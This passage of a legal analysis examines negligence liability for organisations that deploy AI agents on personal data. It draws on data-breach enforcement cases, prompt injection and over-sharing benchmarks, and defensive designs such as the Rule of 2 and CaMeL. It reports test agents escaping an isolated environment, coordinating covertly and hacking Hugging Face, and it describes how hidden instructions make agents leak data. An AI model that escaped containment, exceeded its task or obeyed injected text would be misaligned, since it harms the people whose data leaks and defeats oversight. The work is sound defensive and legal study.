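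The ICO had proposed fining Capita a total of £45 million but settled for £14 million, with £8 million for the parent company as a controller and £6 million for its pensions subsidiary as a processor. After weighing seriousness and mitigating factors, the ICO had arrived at £58.1 million for the two. It cut this by 65% to £20.3 million, mainly because both fines punished the same failures within one corporate group, but also because of Capita's finances and its admission of liability. The settlement then reduced the total by almost a third. The fines do not settle a separate compensation claim by 3,973 people.

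### Inherited systems and forgotten accounts

Australian Clinical Labs bought the assets of another pathology business, Medlab, on 19 December 2021. About two months later, attackers stole the personal information of more than 223,000 people from Medlab's systems. Bright Law's *Case note* explains that the buyer lacked adequate security controls after the purchase. Medlab's systems had weak login checks, and its firewall kept logs for only an hour.

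The company had relied heavily on an outside security firm, which examined only a few of the affected computers and found no sign that the attackers had stolen data. MinterEllison's *Landmark decision* concludes from the case that a company cannot avoid liability just by relying on outside providers.

In October 2025 Justice Halley of the Federal Court ordered Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million, the first civil penalty under Australia's Privacy Act. Of this, A$4.2 million was for poor security and the rest for investigating and reporting the breach too slowly. The company also agreed to contribute A$400,000 to the regulator's costs. Wong's *Australian Clinical Labs* reports that the company and the regulator had already agreed on the facts and the penalty, so there was no contested defence and no later reduction. The court therefore did not have to decide, on disputed evidence,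 how quickly a buyer must repair systems it has just acquired. Two months is a short time for such repairs, and a company that had started them promptly might have had a respectable defence.

In December 2021 a hacker broke into Illuminate Education, an American company that stores student records for schools, using the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier. The hacker reached the data of about 10.1 million students, including health information. The FTC announced a case and a proposed settlement in December 2025. It alleged that a supplier had warned Illuminate about many weaknesses in January 2020, and that the company had kept student data in readable text until at least January 2022.

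The FTC did not fine Illuminate, and because the case settled, no judge tested the allegations or any defence. The order requires the company to run a security programme, delete data it does not need and publish a schedule for how long it keeps the rest. The deletion terms, at least, are more specific than the terms the appeals court struck down in *LabMD*.

### What the same faults might look like with an agent

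Six faults recur in these cases. The table's right-hand column lists a possible counterpart to each in the deployment of an AI agent. These counterparts are inferences, since none of the cases concerned agents.

| Fault | Where it occurred | Possible counterpart with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive access rights | British Airways, Capita | A standing credential that opens every customer's file |
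| Missing multi-factor login | British Airways, Advanced | A permanent access key that works for anyone who steals it |
| Known weaknesses left open | Advanced, Capita, Illuminate | A reported prompt injection flaw that the deployer fixes in one agent but not in others |
| Alerts not acted on | Capita | Warnings about unusual searches that nobody reads while the agent keeps sending replies |
| Unchecked suppliers | British Airways, Australian Clinical Labs | A connected mail or search tool whose security the deployer has never examined |
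| Data kept too long | British Airways, Illuminate | Old diagnoses in the agent's memory or logs |

Capita's "backupadmin" account is probably the closest match to an AI agent's account, since agents also run under service accounts. Staff at the credit business that Guda and colleagues described gave their agent's account far too much access. The ICO cited Microsoft's advice that service accounts should start with ordinary rights and receive more only where the software needs them. Under that advice, the hypothetical insurer would give its agent access to the file of the customer who wrote in and justify any further access separately.

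The British Airways logs are almost as close a parallel. Developers often record everything an agent reads and writes during testing. If the insurer forgot to turn this logging off, it could build up a second, unplanned and unprotected store of medical reports.

Multi-factor authentication is harder to apply to agents because it is designed for people, who can prove their identity with something like a phone. The equivalent for an agent might be a key that expires quickly and works only from the insurer's own systems. That would protect against a thief who stole the key, but not against an agent that logged in properly and sent the wrong report.

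All five companies' breaches involved an intruder, whereas the insurer's misdirected letter may not have. The decisions are therefore better evidence of how a regulator would treat a stolen agent credential than of how it would treat over-sharing by an agent. Restricting access and deleting old data would still reduce the damage in both situations, because the agent would have fewer files to disclose.

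An agent may also do harm faster than Capita's attacker did. Capita's one-hour target would probably have been good enough, because the attacker needed more than four hours to take over the administrator account. An agent that answers one letter a minute would send 60 replies in an hour, and 3,480 in the 58 hours Capita took to respond. If the agent were attaching the wrong reports, a one-hour response would be too late for many of the customers. The insurer would need software that could stop the agent automatically, or at least hold its messages until someone had looked at the alert.

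A company that sells agents might give an explanation like Advanced's, saying that it leaves human approval switched off by default because customers find the interruptions annoying. By the ICO's reasoning, customer reluctance would be a weak excuse, particularly if the vendor never told customers what they were giving up. The deployer could not rely entirely on the vendor either. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) lists lessons for other organisations, including checking how controllers and processors have divided their responsibilities and sharing penetration test results across the whole organisation. An insurer with one agent for claims and another for sales would need to tell the team running the sales agent about any flaw testers found in the claims agent.

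### Hindsight

Regulators judge a company's precautions after a breach has happened, when the missing one tends to look obvious. The researchers Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this effect of hindsight in 1995 by asking people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Among those deciding in advance, 24% thought the city should pay, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had occurred thought it should have paid.

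The main protection against hindsight in these decisions is their reliance on documents published before the breach. Mishcon de Reya's *ICO slashes British Airways GDPR fine to £20m from proposed £183m* (2020) quotes the ICO's view that the airline should have used security measures "available at the time". For Advanced, the ICO relied on Citrix guidance from 2016, national guidance on logins from 2018, the 2020 fix for Zerologon and an official alert about the flaw a month later. It also used the version of the government's Cyber Essentials standard in force at the time of the attack. All of these were public before August 2022.

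The Capita decision shows how easily later knowledge can enter a judgment about past care. The ICO cited a version of a security standard published in June 2024, more than a year after the attack, but noted that the standard had included the relevant controls since 2015. It also cited a consultant's report from March 2024, but only as context for its earlier findings about staffing. The strongest evidence came from Capita's own testers, who had described a very similar method of attack before it was used.

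The ICO treated improvements that Capita made after the attack as evidence that the company could have made them earlier. That is fair evidence that the measures were feasible, but it does little to show that a sensible company would have seen the need for them. US federal courts similarly do not admit evidence of later repairs to prove negligence, although they may admit it to show that a precaution was possible if that is disputed.

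The ICO also considered how long the failures lasted. It dated Advanced's infringement from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, even though hardly anyone could have known about Zerologon until 2020. The early date is defensible for the missing login protection and the lack of scanning, which were already weaknesses, but not for the failure to install the Zerologon patch, which did not yet exist. The ICO took a better approach with Capita by dating the faults separately. It dated the poor network controls from 2018 but the slow response to alerts only from September 2022, the first month for which it had evidence of missed targets.

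Companies have had more success in reducing fines than in overturning findings, but Marriott got one finding dropped. The ICO had provisionally criticised Marriott for incomplete multi-factor authentication. It withdrew the criticism because outside assessors had reported that the protection was in place, and Marriott had been entitled to believe them. The ICO still fined the company £18.4 million in October 2020 for other failures.

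Marriott and Australian Clinical Labs both relied on outside experts. Marriott probably fared better because it had a specific assurance about a specific control, while the laboratory had left much of the job to its consultants. A deployer with an independent report showing that its agent cannot open closed files would be in a position more like Marriott's.

These decisions are also a biased sample, because regulators rarely publish a full account of a company that suffered a breach despite good security. They show what counts as too little security much more clearly than what counts as enough. Capita complained that similar companies had suffered serious attacks without facing enforcement, and the ICO replied that it considers each incident on its own facts. Four of the five cases ended in an agreement, and British Airways did not appeal, so no court has tested the reasoning in a contested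 case. Most of the findings would probably still be upheld, because the companies had left out well-known precautions and several had received explicit warnings.

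## Which failures a deployer is expected to foresee

The companies in those cases could all have known that stolen passwords and unpatched servers were dangerous. But a deployer whose agent sends out the wrong medical report may argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Whether that defence succeeds depends mostly on how precisely the court describes the harm.

### The kind of harm and its exact course

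In 1958 Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open and unattended, under a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy was playing there when a lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed the boy's claim although nobody had expected an explosion, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them.

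American courts broadly agree that foreseeing the kind of harm matters more than foreseeing its exact course, but they can consider foreseeability at three separate points, which *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes.

- **Duty:** a judge may ask whether harm to someone like the claimant was foreseeable at all. Arizona and Wisconsin have dropped the question at this stage, while New York judges look closely at the facts of each case.
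- **Breach:** a jury asks how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was. It does not need to find that the defendant could have foreseen the exact injury.
- **Proximate cause:** a jury asks whether the injury was of the same general nature as the risk the defendant created.

The last two questions look manageable for a claimant suing the insurer. A stranger reading a customer's diagnosis is the same kind of harm whether the agent opened the wrong file, drew on an old case or followed a hidden instruction. But Abungu notes that American claims can also fail at proximate cause if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, so the insurer's lawyers would have good reason to show the jury every search and tool call. In a state like New York, a judge who required proof that this particular error was foreseeable could dismiss the claim at the start, before it reached a jury.

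### Whether unpredictability is an excuse

Some scholars think the foreseeability test works poorly for agents. Abungu traces the argument to writers such as Yavar Bathaee, who asks how a reasonable person could foresee a system's behaviour if the people who built it cannot. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland extend this to precautions, arguing that if nobody can list the ways a system might fail, nobody can say which tests or safeguards would have been enough. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) similarly argues that criminal law may face a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is held responsible for the harm, because neither the developer nor the user can predict what an agent will do and the agent has no legal personality.

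Krook also explains why an agent may depart from its instructions: goals that differ from the user's, prompt injection, invented facts and ordinary errors. For negligence, this list somewhat weakens the argument, because a deployer that knows how an agent can go wrong can take precautions, even if it cannot predict which letter will cause the trouble. Insurers know that an event they cannot predict for one customer can be quite predictable across 200,000.

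Abungu argues that developers choose unpredictability. They adopt complex models because these perform better than simpler, interpretable ones, and they set goals for a model without fixing each step. In Abungu's view, a developer should not escape liability because of unpredictability that it engineered. One objection is that any system this complex is unpredictable. Abungu replies that developers still choose to build such a system and to ignore its known risks.

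That reply is only partly convincing when applied to developers, since nobody knows how to build a simple, transparent model that can answer letters from the public. It is more convincing when applied to deployers. The insurer did not design the model, but it could have kept its clerks, had the agent write drafts for them to check, or given the agent access to fewer files.

Abungu's proposal covers only American personal injury claims against developers. Judges would accept at the duty stage that agents can injure people through misuse, misalignment or malfunction, and juries would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the particular injury was too remote. The proposal excludes purely financial loss, and most victims of a leaked file would have trouble bringing a claim under it. Herbosch and the law professor Gabriel Weil share the broader idea behind the proposal,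 that courts should look at the general type of risk, and this idea does not depend on who the defendant is.

It also has a limit. Krook describes a website where agents can hire people for physical errands. If the insurer's mail agent hired someone to visit a claimant, and the visitor knocked the claimant down the stairs, the insurer could fairly say that it should not have been expected to foresee that kind of harm. Disclosure of personal data is much harder to call unforeseeable, as the evidence on four common failures shows.

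### Prompt injection

An agent that reads mail from the public will sometimes read text that someone wrote to mislead it. Researchers have measured how often agents follow such text since at least 2024, when AgentDojo was released. AgentDojo tests agents on tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software. Its original attacks used fixed wording and now rarely work on leading models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that even the most robust current models fail against more capable attackers.

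The aim of an attack also affects how easy it is to recognise. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared hidden instructions unrelated to the user's request with ones that stay close to it. In their example, a user wants a public announcement of a workshop, without private contact details. A hidden instruction to abandon the announcement is easy to recognise, but one that adds the organiser's private phone number to it looks more like part of the task.

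The study tested seven models on AgentDojo, on a newer set of agent tasks, and on about 1,400 tasks such as question answering and summarising. Each model faced three attack attempts at each point where an attacker could insert text. The table gives the share of those points in AgentDojo where at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Unrelated goal | Incorrect step close to the task | Harmful step close to the task |
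|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |

The last column is the most relevant to personal data because it includes improper disclosures, along with other harmful actions. The rates could be too high for a real deployment, since the software that wrote the attacks had information about what a correct answer looked like and the agents had no extra defences. They could also be too low, because nobody adapted the attacks to a particular model.

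Other settings give very different figures. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that 19.6% of attempts succeeded on average and that more capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-5, for example, failed three times as often as the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested agents controlling a robot arm, and models of the GPT-6 generation followed injected instructions in 82% to 91% of cases. A deployer therefore cannot treat a percentage from one of these papers as the risk in its own deployment.

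The wording of the agent's job also matters. With an older model on banking tasks, *AutoDojo* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action most open and 13.9% when the user specified it fully. An insurer that tells its agent to "deal with" each letter should expect more successful attacks than one that tells it to report the status of a claim.

All these rates apply only once an attack has taken place, so to estimate its own risk the insurer would also need to know how many hostile letters it receives. Suppose that 20 a year contain a hidden instruction and that each has a 4% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak during the year is then about 56%, even though any single attack is unlikely to succeed.

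In June 2025, security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail and documents. An outsider's email could make the assistant disclose internal data without any employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers, but the disclosure was prominent enough that deployers could hardly claim afterward to be unaware of this kind of attack.

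### Over-sharing

An agent can disclose too much personal data even if everyone who writes to it is honest. AgentDAM, a 2025 test of web agents, checked whether they used private information only where a task required it. Two 2026 studies examined newer models in workplace and personal software.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague the office supplies from a list that also included personal shopping. On average, the agents disclosed something they should have withheld in 67.9% of scenarios, and 12 of the 15 did so in more than half. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although Gemini was better at including the information the task required. A deployer that chose its model on task performance alone could therefore have picked one of the worst for privacy.

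*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of 12 combinations of model and agent software, using 936 tasks in 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate, and an agent running on GPT-6 Astra sent the hiring manager details from the candidate's background check. In a single run, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. Over five runs of each task, the share with at least one leak was 4 to 19 percentage points higher. With different agent software, Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks, so a deployer cannot rely on results for the model alone.

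These are stress tests, and the percentages are much higher than an ordinary office should expect. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, and worded the requests to encourage unnecessary disclosure. Goel and Gurevych also searched for scenarios that caused leaks, and say their results are better for ranking agents than for predicting leaks in real use. This matters less for foreseeability, because a claimant has to show that a sensible insurer would have recognised over-sharing as a risk. All 27 tested agents leaked, many of them running on current models, which is good evidence of that. The claimant would need better numbers to show that a particular precaution was worth its cost.

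In the *AgentCIScope* tests, how often agents leaked information depended heavily on its type. On average, they leaked personal preferences 84.7% of the time and travel bookings 76.5%, but Social Security numbers 29.4% and credit card details 17.1%. They also leaked medical conditions less often than most ordinary information. The insurer's agent might therefore handle a diagnosis fairly well and still tell a relative that the customer has booked a trip abroad. A deployer that tested only for the leaks it feared most would miss many of the more likely ones.

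### Leakage through shared memory

Stored memories give an agent more to disclose. CIMemories, a 2025 test, gave models invented profiles with more than 100 facts about each person, where a fact might be appropriate to disclose for one task but not another. As the number of tasks rose from one to 40, the share of facts that GPT-5 had disclosed improperly rose from 0.1% to 9.6%. It reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each request five times. GPT-5 is now an old model, so these rates are out of date, but the way improper disclosures accumulate should concern anyone who plans to run an agent for years.

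*Loose Lips* (2026) extends CIMemories to conversations between agents, where information can travel further than its owner expected. Its example is medical data that a patient would properly share with a doctor but not with a loan officer. An insurer creates a similar route when its claims agent passes summaries to a sales agent.

Both tests concern one person's facts turning up in the wrong setting. The insurer's agent, by contrast, has a memory that can show the model one customer's diagnosis while it answers another customer. Fewer published studies measure this failure, and its rate probably depends heavily on how a deployer divides its memory store. But it may be the easiest of the four to foresee, because the insurer's own software adds the old cases by design, and the AEPD has already questioned the need for them.

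### Actions outside the task

An agent can also take steps that nobody requested, even when no attacker is involved. In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models when its agents left a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The evaluator METR investigated independently and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

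On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It makes several allegations in support:

- OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.
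- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.
- It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- It has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint also alleges that in similar incidents OpenAI's agents gained access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

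Bonta is suing under California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, so the court may never decide what negligence law would have required. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Associated Press, 2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. A nonprofit had already sued over the same attack in September.

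OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. His first point may help OpenAI argue that it was no worse than its competitors. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that METR has told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions to the model, to control models under test. But following common practice does not prove reasonable care, and a problem that every lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. Much would depend on when the labs identified it, because a lesson learned from the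 attack cannot show what OpenAI should have known beforehand.

The attack happened during testing of experimental models, not in a deployment on customer data. According to the complaint, OpenAI removes or leaves out safeguards when it experiments. The case therefore does not show how often a mail agent with ordinary safeguards would exceed its task, and it would be far-fetched to expect the insurer's agent to start hacking other companies.

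The risk that an agent may pursue a legitimate goal in ways its deployer never intended does carry over. If a medical report is missing from a claim file, the insurer's agent might search an employee's mailbox for it or write to the customer's doctor and so disclose the claim. After July 2026 a deployer would struggle to argue that it had no reason to consider this risk. The alleged early signs matter too. If an agent opens files outside its task in March and nobody investigates, a court is unlikely to be sympathetic to the deployer when the agent sends one of those files to a stranger in June.

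### What a deployer is taken to know

Abungu notes that American courts judge a defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time. The date of a failure can therefore decide a case. An insurer that connected an agent to its mailbox in early 2024 could argue that there was little practical experience to learn from. By the end of 2025 that argument would have been weak, at least for prompt injection.

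*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites several documents a deployer could have read by then. The US standards institute NIST published a risk profile for generative AI in 2024. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language models. In December 2025, OpenAI described its continuing work to protect its browser agent from such attacks.

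The month before, Anthropic had published results from a test on coding tasks in which attackers succeeded against a version of its Claude Opus 4.5 model in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. An insurer with a public email address cannot limit how often a stranger writes to it, so it would have had little reason to be reassured by the single-attempt figure. A deployer that bought the model would also find it hard to justify not having read its supplier's safety documents.

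A court should not expect every deployer to follow the research literature. A small insurance broker would have no reason to know about a technical paper published last month, and a specialist's warning about robot arms would be little help in foreseeing problems with email. A court could more fairly expect the broker to read its supplier's documentation, its regulator's advice and widely reported incidents such as EchoLeak. A large insurer with its own security team should know more. For over-sharing, the regulators' texts of 2026 probably matter more than the test results, because a privacy officer is much more likely to have seen them.

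A deployer will find it harder to excuse ignoring its own records than ignoring any publication, because those records concern the same agent, files and customers. Wyndham's second break-in and Capita's test reports counted against those companies for the same reason. A deployer receives a similar warning whenever an employee corrects an agent's draft or a customer returns someone else's letter.

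Suppose employees check 5,000 of the agent's drafts and find three that contain another customer's details. If the sample is typical and the insurer then lets the agent send 100,000 replies a year unchecked, it should expect about 60 such replies a year. That estimate is rough because it rests on only three errors, but it gives the insurer a probability from its own records to use in the Hand formula. If the insurer traced all three errors to the agent's memory, fixed the fault and tested the repair, it could argue that its records gave it no warning of a later leak with an unrelated cause.

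## Limiting what an agent can read, remember and send

If an insurer finds one customer's details in its agent's draft to another customer, it needs to prevent a repeat. Ordinary software can do this more reliably than an instruction to the agent, by refusing to open the other customer's file. An instruction is easier to add, but the model may not follow it, and a hidden instruction in a letter the agent reads may override it.

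Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises deployers to block a tool rather than tell the agent not to use it, especially for riskier actions. The advice appears in its guide to good practice, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Nannini and colleagues, writing about the EU's AI Act, also place the limits on an agent's privileges outside the model.

### Identity and access

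IMDA recommends giving each agent its own cryptographically verifiable identity and making a person or department responsible for the agent. A central register should list every agent so that the organisation can remove accounts it no longer needs. Permissions should normally expire with the task or session, and agents should not be able to pass them to each other. An agent working for an employee should not be able to open anything the employee cannot.

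Short-lived credentials mainly protect against theft. The attackers in the Drift case used stolen tokens for at least ten days, which would have been much harder if each token had expired within minutes. But expiry doesn't stop an agent from logging in properly and then opening the wrong file. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems fit agents badly, because most grant fixed permissions to a single user. An agent may need different access for each task, or act for several people at once.

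Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. At the insurer, ordinary software could match each letter to a policy and give the agent a key to that file only. The agent then couldn't retrieve anyone else's medical report, even if it made a mistake or followed an attacker's instruction. This would probably have prevented the misdirected letter if the other customer's details came from a file, but not if they came from the agent's memory.

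The matching software could still pick the wrong policy. A single file may also contain far more than the reply needs, such as a witness's address. The AEPD therefore suggests limiting data at each step of a task. When an agent answers email, for example, the step that checks the grammar does not need the recipient's name. The step that sends the message needs the name but does not need to analyse the text.

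### Filtering and memory

A deployer can also filter text before it reaches the model. At the credit business that Guda and colleagues describe, a separate step extracted the required fields from each document and removed identifying details, so the model never saw the original. They report that this reduced the risk of prompt injection but did not eliminate it, because an attacker can put an instruction in a field. An attacker could do this in a customer's description of an accident, for example, though not in a field that accepts only a ten-digit policy number.

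Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose case study IMDA published, keeps salaries and bank details away from its payroll agent. The data stay in a protected hardware environment, and the agent receives only reference codes. The insurer could have its agent write replies with placeholders and let ordinary software insert the names and account numbers. This works for a payment confirmation but is less useful when the answer depends on the contents of a medical report.

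Memory needs its own limits because it can carry one customer's data into another customer's letter. The AEPD recommends strict deletion dates for each category of data, and advises deployers to consider dividing the memory, whether physically, by a fixed separation in software, or just with labels that guide a search. Labels are the weakest option, since a bad search can still return the wrong case. The AEPD also suggests switching off long-term storage for some tasks, which it distinguishes from telling the agent to disregard what it has stored.

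Switching storage off also prevents an attacker's instruction from entering memory with one letter and taking effect when the agent handles a later one. Deletion dates are less effective against either problem, because a diagnosis that the insurer deletes after 30 days can still leak on the second day. For routine letters, the insurer might do best to keep only general lessons, such as which form a physiotherapy claim requires, and no past cases.

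### Recipients and outgoing data

A list of permitted tools and services stops an agent from sending data to a company that nobody has approved. It also blocks calls to any services the model invents. The AEPD recommends checking the details of each call as well, using rigid formats where possible. The insurer could allow its agent to reply only to the email address on the customer's file.

The list has to cover web addresses as well as email. The AEPD describes an attack in which a hidden instruction makes the agent load an image from the attacker's server, with stolen data written into the image's web address. The agent sends no message, but the attacker can read the data in the server's records. Meta's design guidance, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), suggests letting an AI travel agent visit only web addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones it has constructed itself.

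None of this would have stopped the insurer's misdirected letter, which went to a real customer at the correct address. The fault was in the content, so the insurer also needs to check each message before the agent sends it. Software can compare every name, policy number and date of birth in a draft with the recipient's file, and hold the message if any belongs to someone else. This simple check would catch many mix-ups.

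A filter that looks for names would miss "the other driver's depression", which identifies a person without naming them. Filters that look for fixed formats, such as card numbers, would also miss the travel plans and personal preferences that agents often leaked in the *AgentCIScope* tests. The AEPD also warns of leaks that build up over many harmless-looking answers, which a check on single messages cannot detect.

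### Isolation and limits on steps

Isolation means running the agent in a closed environment with restricted access to networks and other systems, so that the damage stays inside if an attacker takes control of the agent or it runs faulty code. In its August guidance, the PCPD (2026) recommends separating the agent's working environment from an organisation's own devices and servers. But the insurer's agent needs access to mail and policy files, and isolation cannot prevent misuse of permitted connections. The environment may also have gaps, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

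The AEPD recommends a fixed maximum number of steps for an agent, and "circuit breakers" that stop it automatically if it enters a loop or starts reading large amounts of data. IMDA suggests limiting how often an agent can use its tools. These limits would reduce the number of customers affected by a fault, but an agent could still send a single wrong letter, because that takes only a few steps.

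### The Rule of 2

Each of these controls leaves a gap, so a deployer needs a way to decide which combinations are too dangerous. One attempt is the Rule of 2 from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells developers to combine no more than two of the following in one piece of code: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language, and high privilege. An unsafe language allows errors in how a program uses memory. If code with all three has a bug, a malicious web page may be able to do serious damage. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019, although the AEPD gives 2021.

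Meta published its version for AI agents in October 2025. It also drew on the software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", a warning about agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
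- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. Meta would require a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

The two versions differ despite their similar names. A browser developer can remove one of the three dangers by rewriting the code in a safer language, but an agent developer has no equivalent fix, because every current language model is vulnerable to prompt injection to some degree. Meta in effect assumes that the unsafe component is always present and divides high privilege into two parts, access and action. It presents the rule as necessary only until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions.

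The AEPD adopted the rule in its February 2026 guide as a minimum threshold that a deployer must never cross. It gives the example of an agent that answers email automatically, and says that nobody should allow such an agent to accept messages that might contain an attack, have unrestricted access to sensitive information, and act without supervision all at once. A Spanish deployer whose agent had all three properties would have to explain why it had ignored the warning.

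### Applying the rule to the insurer

The insurer's agent has all three properties. It reads letters from anyone who knows the address, opens files that contain medical reports, and sends replies by itself. Under the rule, the insurer would have to remove one of these properties.

| Properties the agent keeps | How the insurer could arrange it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input and sensitive data | The agent drafts replies and an employee approves them | Speed, staff time and automatic storage of past cases |
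| Sensitive data and power to act | Customers log in and choose a question from a menu | Ordinary letters and attachments |
| Untrusted input and power to act | The agent answers general questions and passes the rest to staff | Every answer that depends on a customer's file |

The first arrangement keeps most of the agent's usefulness. If the insurer sends 100,000 replies a year and each takes two minutes to check, approval takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. The value of this approval depends on how carefully employees read the drafts. The AEPD also counts changes to an agent's long-term memory as actions, so an agent that only drafts letters but automatically saves each case would still have all three properties.

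The second arrangement is harder than it looks because the policy files contain text from outsiders, including old letters, witness statements and invoices. An instruction hidden in an invoice last year is still untrusted input when the agent opens the file today. Meta's solution to a similar problem, in an agent that writes software, is to filter everything the agent reads by author. The insurer could similarly show the agent only entries made by the insurer's own staff.

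The AEPD says the agent in the third arrangement must not have access to sensitive information or personal data. An agent that reads a claims inbox could hardly meet a strict reading of this rule, since the letters are full of both. Meta is slightly more flexible and lets its example research agent use private information that the user includes in the original request. An insurer could use this arrangement to answer questions from the public, but staff would still handle claims correspondence.

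Splitting the work between two agents may be a better compromise. One agent reads the letter and passes on only a policy number and one of 20 question types. A second agent, in a fresh session, opens the file and replies. The second agent never sees the stranger's letter, so very little of an attack can reach it. This stops working if the first agent also sends a free-text summary, because the summary could contain a hidden instruction. IMDA similarly recommends that agents communicate in fixed formats rather than free text. Letters that fit none of the 20 types would go to an employee.

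The rule also has limits that its supporters acknowledge. The AEPD describes it as a general minimum focused on cybersecurity and a good starting point for analysis. It does not address whether the data are accurate and complete, whether the agent uses more data than it needs, or whether special restrictions apply to health data and children. Meta says that following the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

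This gap is serious for the insurer, because an agent that read only trusted input could comply fully with the rule and still attach the wrong medical report. The rule also treats an agent that can see appointment times much like one that can see psychiatric reports, although a court weighing the burden of precautions against the risk would not. A deployer should therefore use the rule to reject dangerous designs, but not as proof that the remaining designs are safe.

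### How well the technical defences work

Meta's exception allows another reliable means of validation to replace a person. So far, whether a technical defence is reliable enough to do this depends on the type of defence and on how much of the agent's usefulness the deployer is willing to lose.

The easiest defence is to choose a model that better resists injected instructions. This adds no step to the agent's work and may cost the deployer nothing beyond the price of the model. In Gong and colleagues' tests, harmful instructions close to the task succeeded less than a quarter as often against the most resistant model as against the least. At those rates, if 20 hostile letters arrived in a year, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 43% with the most resistant model and 94% with the least. Choosing the more resistant model is clearly worthwhile, but it is not enough protection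 for a mailbox connected to medical files.

Filters that look for injected text have done worse than their advertised results suggest. *AutoDojo* tested ten defences on five models, using software that rewrote its attacks after seeing which ones worked. One filter, PIGuard, blocked every standard attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, but let 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeed, even though the attacking software did not know which defence it faced. The paper also cites Nasr and colleagues, whose attackers knew the defence in full and achieved success rates above 90% against many published methods.

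Systems that restrict what the agent can do resisted attacks better. Five defences almost completely stopped the standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but only Progent, which uses rules to limit an agent's tool calls, still did so when the attacks were adapted to get past the defences. Progent blocks any action the rules do not allow, so it does not have to recognise an attack. But someone has to specify the permitted actions clearly, which is difficult if the agent's task is to handle whatever request a letter contains.

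CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, takes this approach further. *ToolFence* (2026) describes how it works:

1. One model, which sees only the trusted user's request, writes a short program for the whole task.
2. A restricted interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
3. A second model, which cannot use any tools, turns untrusted text into structured values such as a date or a policy number.

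The untrusted text therefore never reaches the model that decides what to do. If a letter contains an instruction to forward the file to a stranger, the program still has no step that does so. The interpreter can also refuse to send data to anyone who should not have it.

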